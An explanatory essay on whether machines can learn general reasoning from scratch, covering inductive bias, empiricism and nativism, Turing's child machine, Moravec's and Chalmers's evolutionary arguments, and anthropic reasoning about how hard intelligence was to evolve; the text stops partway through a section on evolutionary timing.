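# Can machines learn general reasoning from scratch, and does human evolution show that they can?

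## What learning from scratch means, and where the question came from

In artificial intelligence, a system learns from scratch when it acquires an ability with little or no prior knowledge. Programs have learned board games this way. A much larger claim is that a machine could learn general reasoning the same way and, with enough experience and computing power, become able to think through problems that nobody prepared it for. People who find this plausible often argue that evolution began with no minds and produced human ones, so it must be possible, and perhaps engineers can do it too.

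That claim mixes the question of whether machines can reason generally at all with the question of whether they can learn to do so without knowledge inherited from people or from evolution. A program that learned from a library of human writing could settle the first question but not the second.

### The basic terms

General reasoning means drawing correct conclusions and making workable plans in unfamiliar problems of many kinds. The problems must be unfamiliar because, as the AI researcher François Chollet pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a developer can reach almost any level of skill at one task with enough built-in knowledge or practice data. A high score at chess is therefore weak evidence that a program could learn anything else. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over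 some range of tasks. On this definition generality comes in degrees, and people are not fully general. They can find near-optimal short routes through a small map of cities almost at a glance, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Matching human generality is a meaningful target, but unlimited generality probably isn't.

Most of the learners in this subject are neural networks. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, describe these as networks of simple neuron-like units that together perform complex computations. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the network's error. Before training, the weights are usually random numbers, which is what people mean when they say a network starts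 blank.

Pretraining means training a network on a large body of data, usually human text, before training it on a particular task. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward signal, such as the score in a video game. When the learner plays against a copy of itself, the method is called self-play.

Inductive bias, the least familiar term, is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. Suppose five measurements fall on a straight line. The line fits them perfectly, but so do infinitely many wiggly curves, which give different values for a sixth measurement. Since all of them fit the data equally well, something in the learner has to determine which one it picks.

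There are two ways to put that something in. A hard bias rules the wiggly curves out by allowing only straight lines. A soft bias allows every curve and charges more for the complicated ones. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a version that fits on one line. Let the curve be w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to some high power, and have the learner minimise

misfit to the data + γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + γ²w₂² + …, with γ greater than 1.

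With γ at 10, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 100 on the squared term and 100,000 on the fifth power, so the curve bends only when the better fit to the data outweighs the penalty. Wilson compared a second-order curve, an unpenalised fifteenth-order curve and a penalised fifteenth-order curve on three problems of different complexity, with small and large samples. The penalised curve matched or beat the other two in every case.

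Every learner has some bias. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) treats bias as a requirement for any learning method, and the no-free-lunch theorem gives a mathematical reason for it. Since every learner must assume something, the dispute is about how few assumptions are enough to learn general reasoning.

### Blank paper and its critics

Philosophers had this dispute long before machines could learn. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions an uneducated slave about squares until the slave arrives at a version of the Pythagorean theorem. Plato took this to show that the knowledge was already in the slave and that learning is a kind of recollection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness*, sceptics reply that Socrates' questions give the slave the answers. The same worry comes up whenever someone reports that a machine worked something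 out unaided.

John Locke, in *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), took the other side. Suppose the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters", he wrote. Where do its contents come from? From experience. Locke thought simplicity favoured him, since both parties agree that experience does some of the work, and if it can do all of it then innate ideas are idle. (Innate means present before learning begins, whether genes or programmers put it there.)

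The mind that Locke compared to blank paper is less empty than its reputation suggests, because it starts without ideas but with the powers to work on them. He used "experience" to mean both what the senses deliver and what the mind notices about its own operations, such as doubting, reasoning and willing. Those operations come from powers that he called "intrinsical and proper" to the mind.

Locke's critics disputed his account of both the mind's contents and its machinery. Leibniz compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already mark out a figure of Hercules, and suggested that some of what is inborn might consist of ways of thinking rather than thoughts. Kant held that the mind imposes space, time and causality on whatever the senses deliver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a digital camera. Every photograph it takes has a grid of pixels that comes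 from the camera rather than the scene, yet a new camera contains no picture of a grid. Similarly, a structure can shape everything a learner takes in without being knowledge stored in the learner.

By the early twentieth century, the empiricists, who followed Locke, had more or less won the debate. The linguist Noam Chomsky reopened it in the 1960s with the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which is about how children learn grammar. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) discusses a version by Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, which is roughly this. Children learn language either from the data alone or with innate help. From the data alone, they could never learn anything for which they lack crucial evidence. But they do learn such things, so they have innate help. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus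 Argument* (2026) gives an example. No parent explains that "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not a sentence of English, but children come to know it anyway.

Empiricists mostly dispute the third step, saying that ordinary speech contains more indirect evidence than Chomsky's side allows. The argument also needs further premises to reach Chomsky's conclusion that children are born with a universal grammar specific to language. If children settle on one grammar where the evidence permits several, they must have an inductive bias, but that bias could be a broad preference for simple patterns.

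Neural language models have changed this debate without settling it. They learn grammar without being given a linguist's rules, which seems to support Locke, but the linguist Marco Baroni, quoted in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, holds that the mathematical structure of these networks contains substantial assumptions that help with language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of an article on language models, adds that the hard limits on what a large network can represent matter less to its learning than its soft preferences within those limits. On that view, the models add to the list of biases that might be innate in people.

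### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing raised the question for machines in 1948, in a report for the National Physical Laboratory in London. He described networks of simple neuron-like units, wired together largely at random, and called them unorganised machines. He suggested that an infant's cortex is such a machine, and that "suitable interfering training" organises it. He thought this idea fit well with evolution and genetics. He held that, with enough units, such a network could be trained to do anything a computer can do, and he proposed simulating both the network and its training on a computer.

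Two years later, Turing (1950) estimated how long it would take to program a machine by hand to pass for a person in conversation. In the paper, which introduced what people now call the Turing test, he guessed that the machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers could write that much in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He thought a faster method seemed desirable.

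Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, instead of trying to write an adult mind directly. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that if the mechanism is slight, programmers can copy it. He called this a hope and offered no evidence about infants here.

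Turing did not expect anyone to build a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure whether a change is an improvement, and an intelligent observer should be able to tell sooner. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it.

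Both reasons are good, but both depend on the experimenter's intelligence, which came from evolution and schooling. Every time the experimenter diagnoses a fault and designs a repair, some human knowledge goes into the machine. Turing's shortcut therefore supports optimism about machine reasoning, but not the idea that a machine could learn to reason without inheriting anything.

Turing proposed to start teaching the machine with rewards and punishments. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely, which is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. Turing also saw the method's main weakness. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for each wrong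 guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So Turing also wanted a language in which the teacher could give the machine orders.

Turing had already taught one such machine a few things, but he said his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He wrote that the child machine could be made as simple as possible or given a complete built-in system of logical inference. Lake and colleagues link his picture of the child's mind as an empty notebook to behaviourism, the dominant psychology of his day. Chollet thinks that many researchers have since slipped into a modern version of this picture, with a randomly initialised neural network in place of the notebook. He considers both this picture and its rival, the mind as a collection of special-purpose programs, mistaken.

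### What a blank slate would leave out

How blank is blank? The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a way to keep count:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a program that reads handwriting, a would include the rule that adjusts the weights, r the arrangement of the input as a grid of pixels, k any facts about letters that the programmer put in, and e the training images. A true blank slate would set k and r to zero and have only a minimal a, such as a single operation that adjusts weights in response to reward, so everything else would have to come from experience.

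This formula is useful as a checklist but not for calculation, since Marcus does not say what f is and the categories overlap. Marcus applied it to a program from the company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games in 2015. The program received the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had no rules of any game, no representations made for a particular game, and no procedure for searching through future moves. It was about as close to a blank slate as well-known systems had come, but its designers had still built in convolution.

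Convolution is the standard example of a built-in assumption. Suppose a network takes in an image 16 pixels on a side, or 256 pixels in all, and its first layer has 64 units. If every unit connects to every pixel, there are 64 × 256 = 16,384 weights to learn. If each unit connects only to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the count drops to 1,600, and the design now assumes that pixels close together have more to do with each other than pixels far apart. If all 64 units also use the same 25 weights, each on its own patch, only those 25 weights remain to be learned. This adds a second assumption, that a pen stroke is the same stroke wherever it falls on the page. (Real networks use several such sets of weights, one for each kind of feature.) The programmer builds both assumptions into the wiring but chooses none of the 25 weights, which start out random.

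Yann LeCun, who later argued against Marcus in 2017 that almost nothing needs to be built in, helped make this technique famous. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), he wrote that a network generalises well only if its architecture contains some prior knowledge of the problem, and that the designer should leave as few free parameters as possible without weakening the network too much.

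Later researchers removed the assumptions to see what would happen. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) states that networks with less built-in bias need more data, more computation and larger models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an earlier attempt with fully connected networks had reached only 74.3 per cent accuracy even with help from a trained network, and the 2020 work closed much of the remaining gap to convolutional networks. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) went further with a transformer, the network design behind most language models. The transformer received each picture as an unordered set of single pixels and had to learn which positions are neighbours. This worked in three case studies. Wilson cites a finding that trained image transformers can respond more consistently to a shifted picture than convolutional networks do,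 because small sampling errors break the symmetry that the convolutional design is supposed to guarantee.

A network can therefore learn this particular piece of innate structure if it has enough training data. In Marcus's terms, r can shrink if e grows. This is evidence for the empiricist side, but it concerns one assumption about images, which are plentiful. It does not follow that data can replace every innate assumption in the same way.

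### Three senses of "from scratch"

Researchers use "from scratch" to mean at least three things, and a result that counts as from scratch in one sense may not in another.

**Without human examples** means that the learner has no human demonstrations or solutions, though it may have rules or an automatic checker. The usual example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. This sense restricts only e, so the programmers can build in as much as they like. Marcus complained that AlphaZero's programmers had built in a good deal.

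**Without pretraining** means that the network starts from random weights and sees only data from the task at hand. One example is the network that LeCun and others trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. According to Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, it had about 1,000 neurons and learned from 7,291 small images of digits. It still learned from human examples, because people had labelled the digits, and its designers had built in convolution.

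**Without a designed learning rule** means that a search process, rather than a person, finds the method of learning. This is the most demanding of the three with respect to a. The clearest example is biological, since natural selection produced the way brains change with experience. Turing's child machine would not qualify, because his experimenter thinks up the mutations.

In the biological example, it is unclear who the learner is. The whole line of descent from the first cells onward began with no knowledge and ended with human reasoning, whereas a baby begins with whatever its ancestors' genes supply. Marcus rejects the idea that the line of descent is a learner. He argues that calling evolution a form of learning makes the word so broad that Plato and Locke would have nothing to disagree about, and rock formations might as well count as learned. He regards evolution as a way of building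 prior knowledge into a creature. This is a strong objection to anyone who cites evolution to show that a randomly initialised network needs nothing built in. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that a search with no designer can produce a reasoner, because that claim does not depend on calling evolution learning.

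## The argument from evolution, premise by premise

The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers can produce machine intelligence. Its best-known advocates are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, who used it to argue that people will build machines as intelligent as themselves. Neither said that those machines would have to learn from scratch, and the argument needs extra premises to have any bearing on that.

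### Moravec and the birds

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, blamed the slow progress of AI on weak computers. He estimated that they were a million times less powerful than a human nervous system, and he thought that electronics could close the gap in a decade. He considered the rest of the job manageable because intelligence had evolved separately in several branches of the animal kingdom, which gave him "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared this to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. The early aircraft lacked power, and with enough power, he wrote, "a shingle will fly". He made the argument again in *Mind Children* (1988).

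*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), a revised version of the essay, is more cautious about timing and makes his hidden premise more explicit. Moravec wrote that if a device is too difficult for human technology to design, nobody should expect to find it in nature, and that if it did evolve, designing one as good cannot be impossibly difficult. Each statement is the contrapositive of the other, so they make the same claim, which still needs independent support.

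Moravec supported this with an argument about search. Suppose a design has 20 parts and each could be any of 10 types. Trying every combination takes 10²⁰ trials. Building the design as four subassemblies of five parts takes 400,000 trials (4 × 10⁵) plus some planning, although the result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design. Evolution worked in stages like this, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals, and the same arithmetic applies to engineering. This explains why anything that evolved must be reachable by steps that each take a feasible amount of search. It doesn't show that engineers will find those steps, or that a search that was feasible for a planet is feasible for a laboratory.

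John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, wrote a page of objections within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he shared Moravec's general optimism but saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would be enough, even with a billion times the computing power. He also wrote that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. Shulman therefore treats evolution's success as an upper bound on how difficult a problem is. That bound holds only if engineers can do whatever evolution did, which is the premise in question.

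Flight is a good test of the premise because both evolution and engineers have solved it. The research group AI Impacts (2020) compared two flying animals with ten machines. The best machine was 50 times as efficient as the best animal when efficiency was measured as mass times distance per unit of energy. But the best animal was about 200 times as efficient as the best machine in distance per unit of energy, a measure that favours light flyers. Engineers therefore matched evolution, but whether they surpassed it depends on the measure.

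Aeroplanes also developed differently from birds. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* raises the worry that engineers might have to evolve flying machines through generations of crashes, as birds evolved. The researcher Steven Byrnes points out, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, that nobody did this. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, and engineers worked out the principles of flight, then built and tested machines. Because aeroplanes contain so much human knowledge, they support the view that machines can reason, but not the view that machines can learn to reason from scratch.

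### Chalmers's three lines

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument in numbered steps:

1. "Evolution produced human-level intelligence."
2. If it did, "then we can produce AI (before long)."
3. So, "absent defeaters, there will be AI (before long)."

Chalmers used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster or a decision not to try. The argument depends mostly on the second step. His reason for it was that evolution had no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to get the same result much faster.

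Chalmers also listed ways to resist this step: evolution might have had supernatural help, a history too complex for anyone to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. To answer these objections, he suggested adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to the first two steps. This makes the second step easier to accept but the first harder. As he acknowledged, someone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck will now reject the first step instead. The overwhelming evidence that humans evolved isn't evidence that they did so without such luck.

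Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers demoted the argument to a secondary role, preferring to rely on the possibility of simulating a human brain. One commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, had objected that evolution might be too complex to reproduce. Chalmers answered that engineers need only some process that also yields intelligence, even if it takes quite a different route. This is a fair answer, but the more the engineers' route differs from evolution's, the less evolution's start with no knowledge supports the claim that machines can learn from scratch.

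### Two arguments in one

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguished two arguments. The argument from problem difficulty holds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so the problem can't be all that hard and engineers will solve it somehow. The argument from evolutionary algorithms holds that engineers can run something like evolution on a computer. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that copies candidates with random changes and keeps those that score best. The two arguments share their first two premises.

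| Premise | Problem difficulty | Evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution produced human intelligence. | Needed | Needed |
| If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce. | Needed | Needed |
| If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Needed | Not needed |
| If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. | Needed | Not needed |
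| Computers will before long be fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to humans. | Not needed | Needed |
| **Conclusion** | Engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long. | Engineers will before long be able to evolve it. |

"Non-hard" means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In the opposite scenario, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops it. Shulman and Bostrom's main point is that human evolution does not by itself show which scenario is true, because in both, anyone who asks the question will be on a planet where such intelligence evolved.

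Someone might accept the step from what evolution did to what engineers can do because researchers keep finding clever new methods, but then the evidence comes from the record of research and not from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone with enough confidence in researchers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since they could expect researchers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution. The argument from problem difficulty is therefore most useful to people who think engineers can solve problems that were manageable for evolution, but perhaps not much harder ones.

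The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on a premise about computing power rather than on the ability of engineers. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that a straightforward rerun of evolution would require more computing power than would be available even after another century of steady growth. This is still the version that matters for learning from scratch, because the argument from problem difficulty would still succeed if engineers wrote every rule of reasoning by hand.

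### "Given enough time"

The claim that a machine could learn general reasoning because evolution produced it needs a time limit, since without one it is nearly empty. Moravec, Chalmers, and Shulman and Bostrom all set some limit, but people often say only that a machine could do it given enough time.

A program could, given enough time, print every possible string of a billion binary digits, the storage that Turing guessed his machine would need. There are 2 to the power of a billion such strings, a number with about 301 million digits. If any of them encodes a program that can reason, this process will eventually produce it. But the printing program won't have learned anything, and it can't identify which string is the right one.

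Evolution had far less time than that. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Baum used it to argue that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force. Human evolution is interesting evidence because the search succeeded with so few trials, and dropping the time limit discards the most informative part of that evidence.

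Extra time also doesn't help a process that has stopped improving. Natural selection can get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse. Shulman and Bostrom describe a worse possibility, in which the first nervous systems to evolve can't lead to human-level intelligence and occupy the niches where a better kind might have developed. Life on such a planet could continue for a very long time without producing a reasoner. A network whose training has stalled is in a similar position, except that its engineers can notice and try something else.

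The phrase also combines three separate claims. The first is that a physical system nobody designed can, in principle, reason generally. Human evolution establishes this. Chalmers thinks the weight of evidence suggests that the brain is a machine, and if it is, there is no obvious reason why an artificial system couldn't reason too.

A stronger claim is that engineers can build a reasoner with the resources they have or will soon have. Supporting this claim takes two premises beyond the fact of evolution. One is that evolution was not extraordinarily lucky, and the other concerns either engineers' ability or their computers.

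The claim that engineers can build a reasoning machine by letting a system learn from scratch needs still more support, because it is also a claim about the method. Suppose someone scans a human brain and simulates it neuron by neuron, which is one of the methods Chalmers considered. The simulation would be a reasoning machine built with available resources, but it would start with everything that evolution and a human life had put into that brain. Chalmers's conclusion would be true even though nothing had learned from scratch.

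### Does evolution count as starting from nothing?

Defenders of learning from scratch can reply that evolution itself worked that way. Marcus, however, regards evolution, including simulated evolution, as a way of building in prior knowledge. An animal may do better to be born with an ability even if it could learn it. A baby ibex on the side of a cliff, for example, can't safely learn about falling by trial and error. Marcus warns that an AI system built to relearn everything would have to repeat a large part of billions of years of evolution.

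This counts against comparing a blank network with a baby, but a defender of the argument can treat evolution and lifetime learning as a single process. In terms of Marcus's formula, that process started with no innate knowledge. Its algorithm was copying with variation and selection, its format was whatever chemistry allowed, and its experience was the whole history of life. The process comes close to his description of a true blank slate, and it produced human reasoning.

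*Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020) supports this comparison. It likens evolution to a pretrained model, with natural selection as the training signal, and suggests that training a network from random weights may be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept.

I think the reply works, but it's expensive.

The defender can no longer point to how quickly children learn, because a child's learning is only the last stage of the process, and a blank network has to do the work of the earlier stages too. Moravec noted that evolution also produced mechanisms that sped it up, such as sex and the encoding of genes in DNA, then learning after birth, and finally culture. Culture was slow to start because, as Byrnes observes, early humans had no reason to share ideas unless others listened, or to listen unless others shared. A machine that inherited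 nothing would have to develop some substitute for all these mechanisms.

### What plays evolution's part in AI

Anyone who applies the argument to AI has to decide which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. The argument supports a different conclusion with each of the four main candidates.

| Evolution's counterpart | What people supply | What the argument supports |
|---|---|---|
| The whole training run | Network design, learning rule, goal, data or environment | Reasoning without pretraining, if training searches as well as evolution did |
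| Pretraining on human text | All of the above, plus a record of human thought | Machine reasoning, but not from scratch |
| A search over learning rules | The range of possible rules, the scoring, the practice tasks | Reasoning without a designed learning rule, at great cost |
| The researchers | The design itself | Machine reasoning by ordinary engineering |

One version of the argument compares evolution to a machine's whole training run. Byrnes illustrates its appeal with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An outer algorithm, the learning rule, repeatedly edits an inner algorithm that plays the game, much as evolution edited the brain through the genome. But evolution produced people, who can learn what they need to answer a hard question without evolving further, whereas training on Pac-Man may produce only a Pac-Man player. The argument therefore applies to machines only if training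 produces something that can handle unfamiliar problems. Some writers expect training to create a fast inner learner, as evolution did, but *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the leap in human abilities happened for reasons specific to evolution.

**Pretraining on human text.** The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has compared pretraining to evolution, and both do give later learning a head start. But pretraining uses text written by people who could already reason, while evolution produced reasoning without such examples. A pretrained model that reasons well therefore shows that machines can reason, but not that they can learn to do so from scratch.

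**A search over learning rules** is the closest match to what evolution did, because evolution found the rules by which brains learn. The argument from evolutionary algorithms also applies most directly here. Byrnes, writing when GPT-3 was a leading language model, thought that AI was unlikely to develop this way. He argued that automated search suits programs that need little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers, whereas learning rules are simple and need a lot of compute to run. If testing one rule takes a week of training, testing a million takes about 19,000 machine-years. He added that people had invented every well-known learning rule.

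The point about expense is strong, but the point about simplicity is weaker, because a simple rule is easier for a search to find as well as for people to invent. The track record shows what researchers had tried and made work by then, which is a poor guide to what a much larger search could do.

Byrnes prefers to compare evolution to the engineers who build the system, much as Turing did in his plan for a child machine. The genome then corresponds to the code the engineers write, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained system. On this comparison, the argument from evolution becomes the argument from problem difficulty. It also gives the least support to learning from scratch, because although the network may start with random weights, people who already know how to reason wrote its code.

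### Can engineers replace natural selection?

In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, the philosopher Oisin Deery argues that a species' survival needs both shape its intelligence and provide the proper measure of it. Artificial systems have no history of being shaped by such needs, so engineers would have to represent that history explicitly or replicate it. Deery says they can do neither, and concludes that nobody can currently build systems that are intelligent in anything like the way evolved animals are.

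That conclusion still allows that a machine could draw correct inferences and make workable plans in unfamiliar situations without being intelligent in the way an octopus is. Chalmers avoids the issue by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, which makes a system's history irrelevant. Deery's case also rests partly on the claim that it is unclear how to supply an equivalent, which is weaker than claiming that nobody can.

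The contrast between evolved and artificial systems may also be less sharp than Deery suggests. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Developers vary their designs, keep the ones that do well and build on them, which resembles natural selection in some ways but not others. Shulman and Bostrom expect an artificial environment to be more efficient than a natural one for evolving intelligence. Engineers could reward abstract reasoning directly, whereas much of natural selection acts on traits such as disease resistance, and it often works against intelligence because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature.

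But to reward reasoning directly, someone has to decide what counts as good reasoning and build tasks that test for it. Natural selection didn't need anyone to do that, because creatures poorly suited to their environment died or left fewer offspring. Deery's objection shows that a learner starting from random weights would still inherit its goal from people, but it doesn't show that engineers can't build a machine that reasons.

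## What the history of life shows about luck

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't settle this, because anyone able to consider the question would find that it had evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was.

This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers only see worlds that contain observers. The physicist Brandon Carter explained it with a barn that is losing wheat. Mice and rats are equally likely culprits, and someone sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small to hold a rat, the catch is no evidence against rats. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, argued that finding life on Earth is like catching that mouse. Earth had to have life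 before anyone could inspect it, so its life is no evidence about whether habitable planets usually have any, though finding life on a second planet picked at random would be.

Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so its presence on Earth is evidence that sonar isn't very hard to evolve. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, someone thinks it equally likely that 1% of planets with observers have sonar and that all of them do. Finding sonar on Earth then makes the second theory 100 times as likely as the first. Nobody can make the same update for intelligence, or for anything that intelligence required, such as nervous systems, complex cells and the origin of life.

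### Two ways to reason from your own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence about the role of luck in evolution. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main positions with a thought experiment called God's coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You know all this, and you wake up in one of the rooms. How likely is heads, and how likely is it once you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10?

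Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, which here means everyone God created. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely, because you would find yourself in some room either way. Everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads, but only 10 in 1,000 do if it landed tails. Seeing a low number therefore makes the odds 100 to 1 in favor of heads, a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

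Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories on which more observers exist, other things being equal. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see the number, tails is a hundred times as likely. The low number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two adjustments cancel.

| Probability of heads | Before seeing the room number | After seeing a number from 1 to 10 |
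|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-Sampling plus Self-Indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

In the case of evolution, the coin corresponds to how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or nearly impossible. Under Self-Sampling, their existence therefore leaves the odds unchanged, as Carter's mouse did. One weakness of this approach is that the result depends on which reference class someone chooses. In the coin example, if the class contains only people who have already found a low number on their door, the probability of heads stays at 1/2 throughout.

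Self-Indication gives a very different answer. If most living planets produce human-level intelligence (the easy scenario), rather than only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ (the hard scenario), there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, and this assumption favours the easy scenario by the same factor. Even if the biological evidence made the hard scenario a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times as likely as the easy one, the easy scenario would still be favoured by 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1.

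Self-Indication favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, but only up to a point. It favours hypotheses on which more observers have our evidence, and we see an old planet and no aliens. If intelligence always appeared early, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth. If it were very common, someone might have colonised Earth before people evolved. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that Self-Indication allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not astronomically rare.

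Many people object that this conclusion barely depends on biology. Shulman calls it "almost an a priori argument", since almost any fossil record would lead to the same result. The assumption also has the strange consequence that anyone who gives even a small probability to an infinite world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a theory that every planet has an absurdly large number of copies on "other planes". Self-Indication would make this theory hard to refute, because the number of observers would outweigh its implausibility.

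Anyone who accepts these consequences can rely on the premise that intelligence wasn't hard to evolve, but everyone else needs evidence for it that can't be explained by the selection effect.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line of descent. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore informative even under Self-Sampling.

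The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with a primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses still evolved large central nervous systems, with more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have. They remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. The line leading to crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks them with the non-human great apes for traits including tool use, number sense and empathy.

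When a change evolves in a second lineage, that is strong evidence that it did not require extreme luck. Suppose a change takes β years on average, with the same chance of happening every year, and a second lineage has had τ years to make it. The chance that it has done so is 1 − e^(−τ/β), or roughly τ/β when β is much longer than τ. If the average wait were 500 billion years, a lineage with 500 million years would succeed about one time in a thousand. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this reasoning to exclude multicellular life as a candidate for extreme luck, since it seems to have evolved more than 40 times. The same reasoning counts heavily against any theory that the evolution of a crow's brain from a worm's nervous system was nearly impossible.

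But all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor. As far as anyone knows, nervous systems like these evolved only once, so their origin could have taken any amount of luck and the selection effect would hide it. The common ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes have evolved in many lineages, with very different anatomy, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. An obscure gene or piece of cell machinery might similarly have made large brains possible in every line that later grew one, and counting clever animals today would not reveal whether getting it took enormous luck.

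It's also possible that the intelligence of these animals couldn't develop into general reasoning. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody can turn one into a general reasoner by making it bigger. Enlarging an octopus brain might not produce general reasoning either.

No other living species has human-level intelligence. This may be because it is hard to evolve, or because the first species to evolve it prevented others from doing so. People have driven many species to extinction and become the dominant tool users. If the first technological species usually does this, most civilisations will find themselves alone on their planets, even where the last step to human-level intelligence was easy. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, add that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times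 among our close relatives, and that whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction is still debated. But Neanderthals were so closely related to us that they provide little evidence about how easily more distantly related animals could evolve such intelligence.

### What the timing shows

Timing provides evidence about evolutionary steps that happened only once. Carter noticed that evolution took about 4 billion years to produce people and that the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years. The two figures are within a factor of about two and a half of each other, which needs explaining because one depends on biology and the other on nuclear physics.

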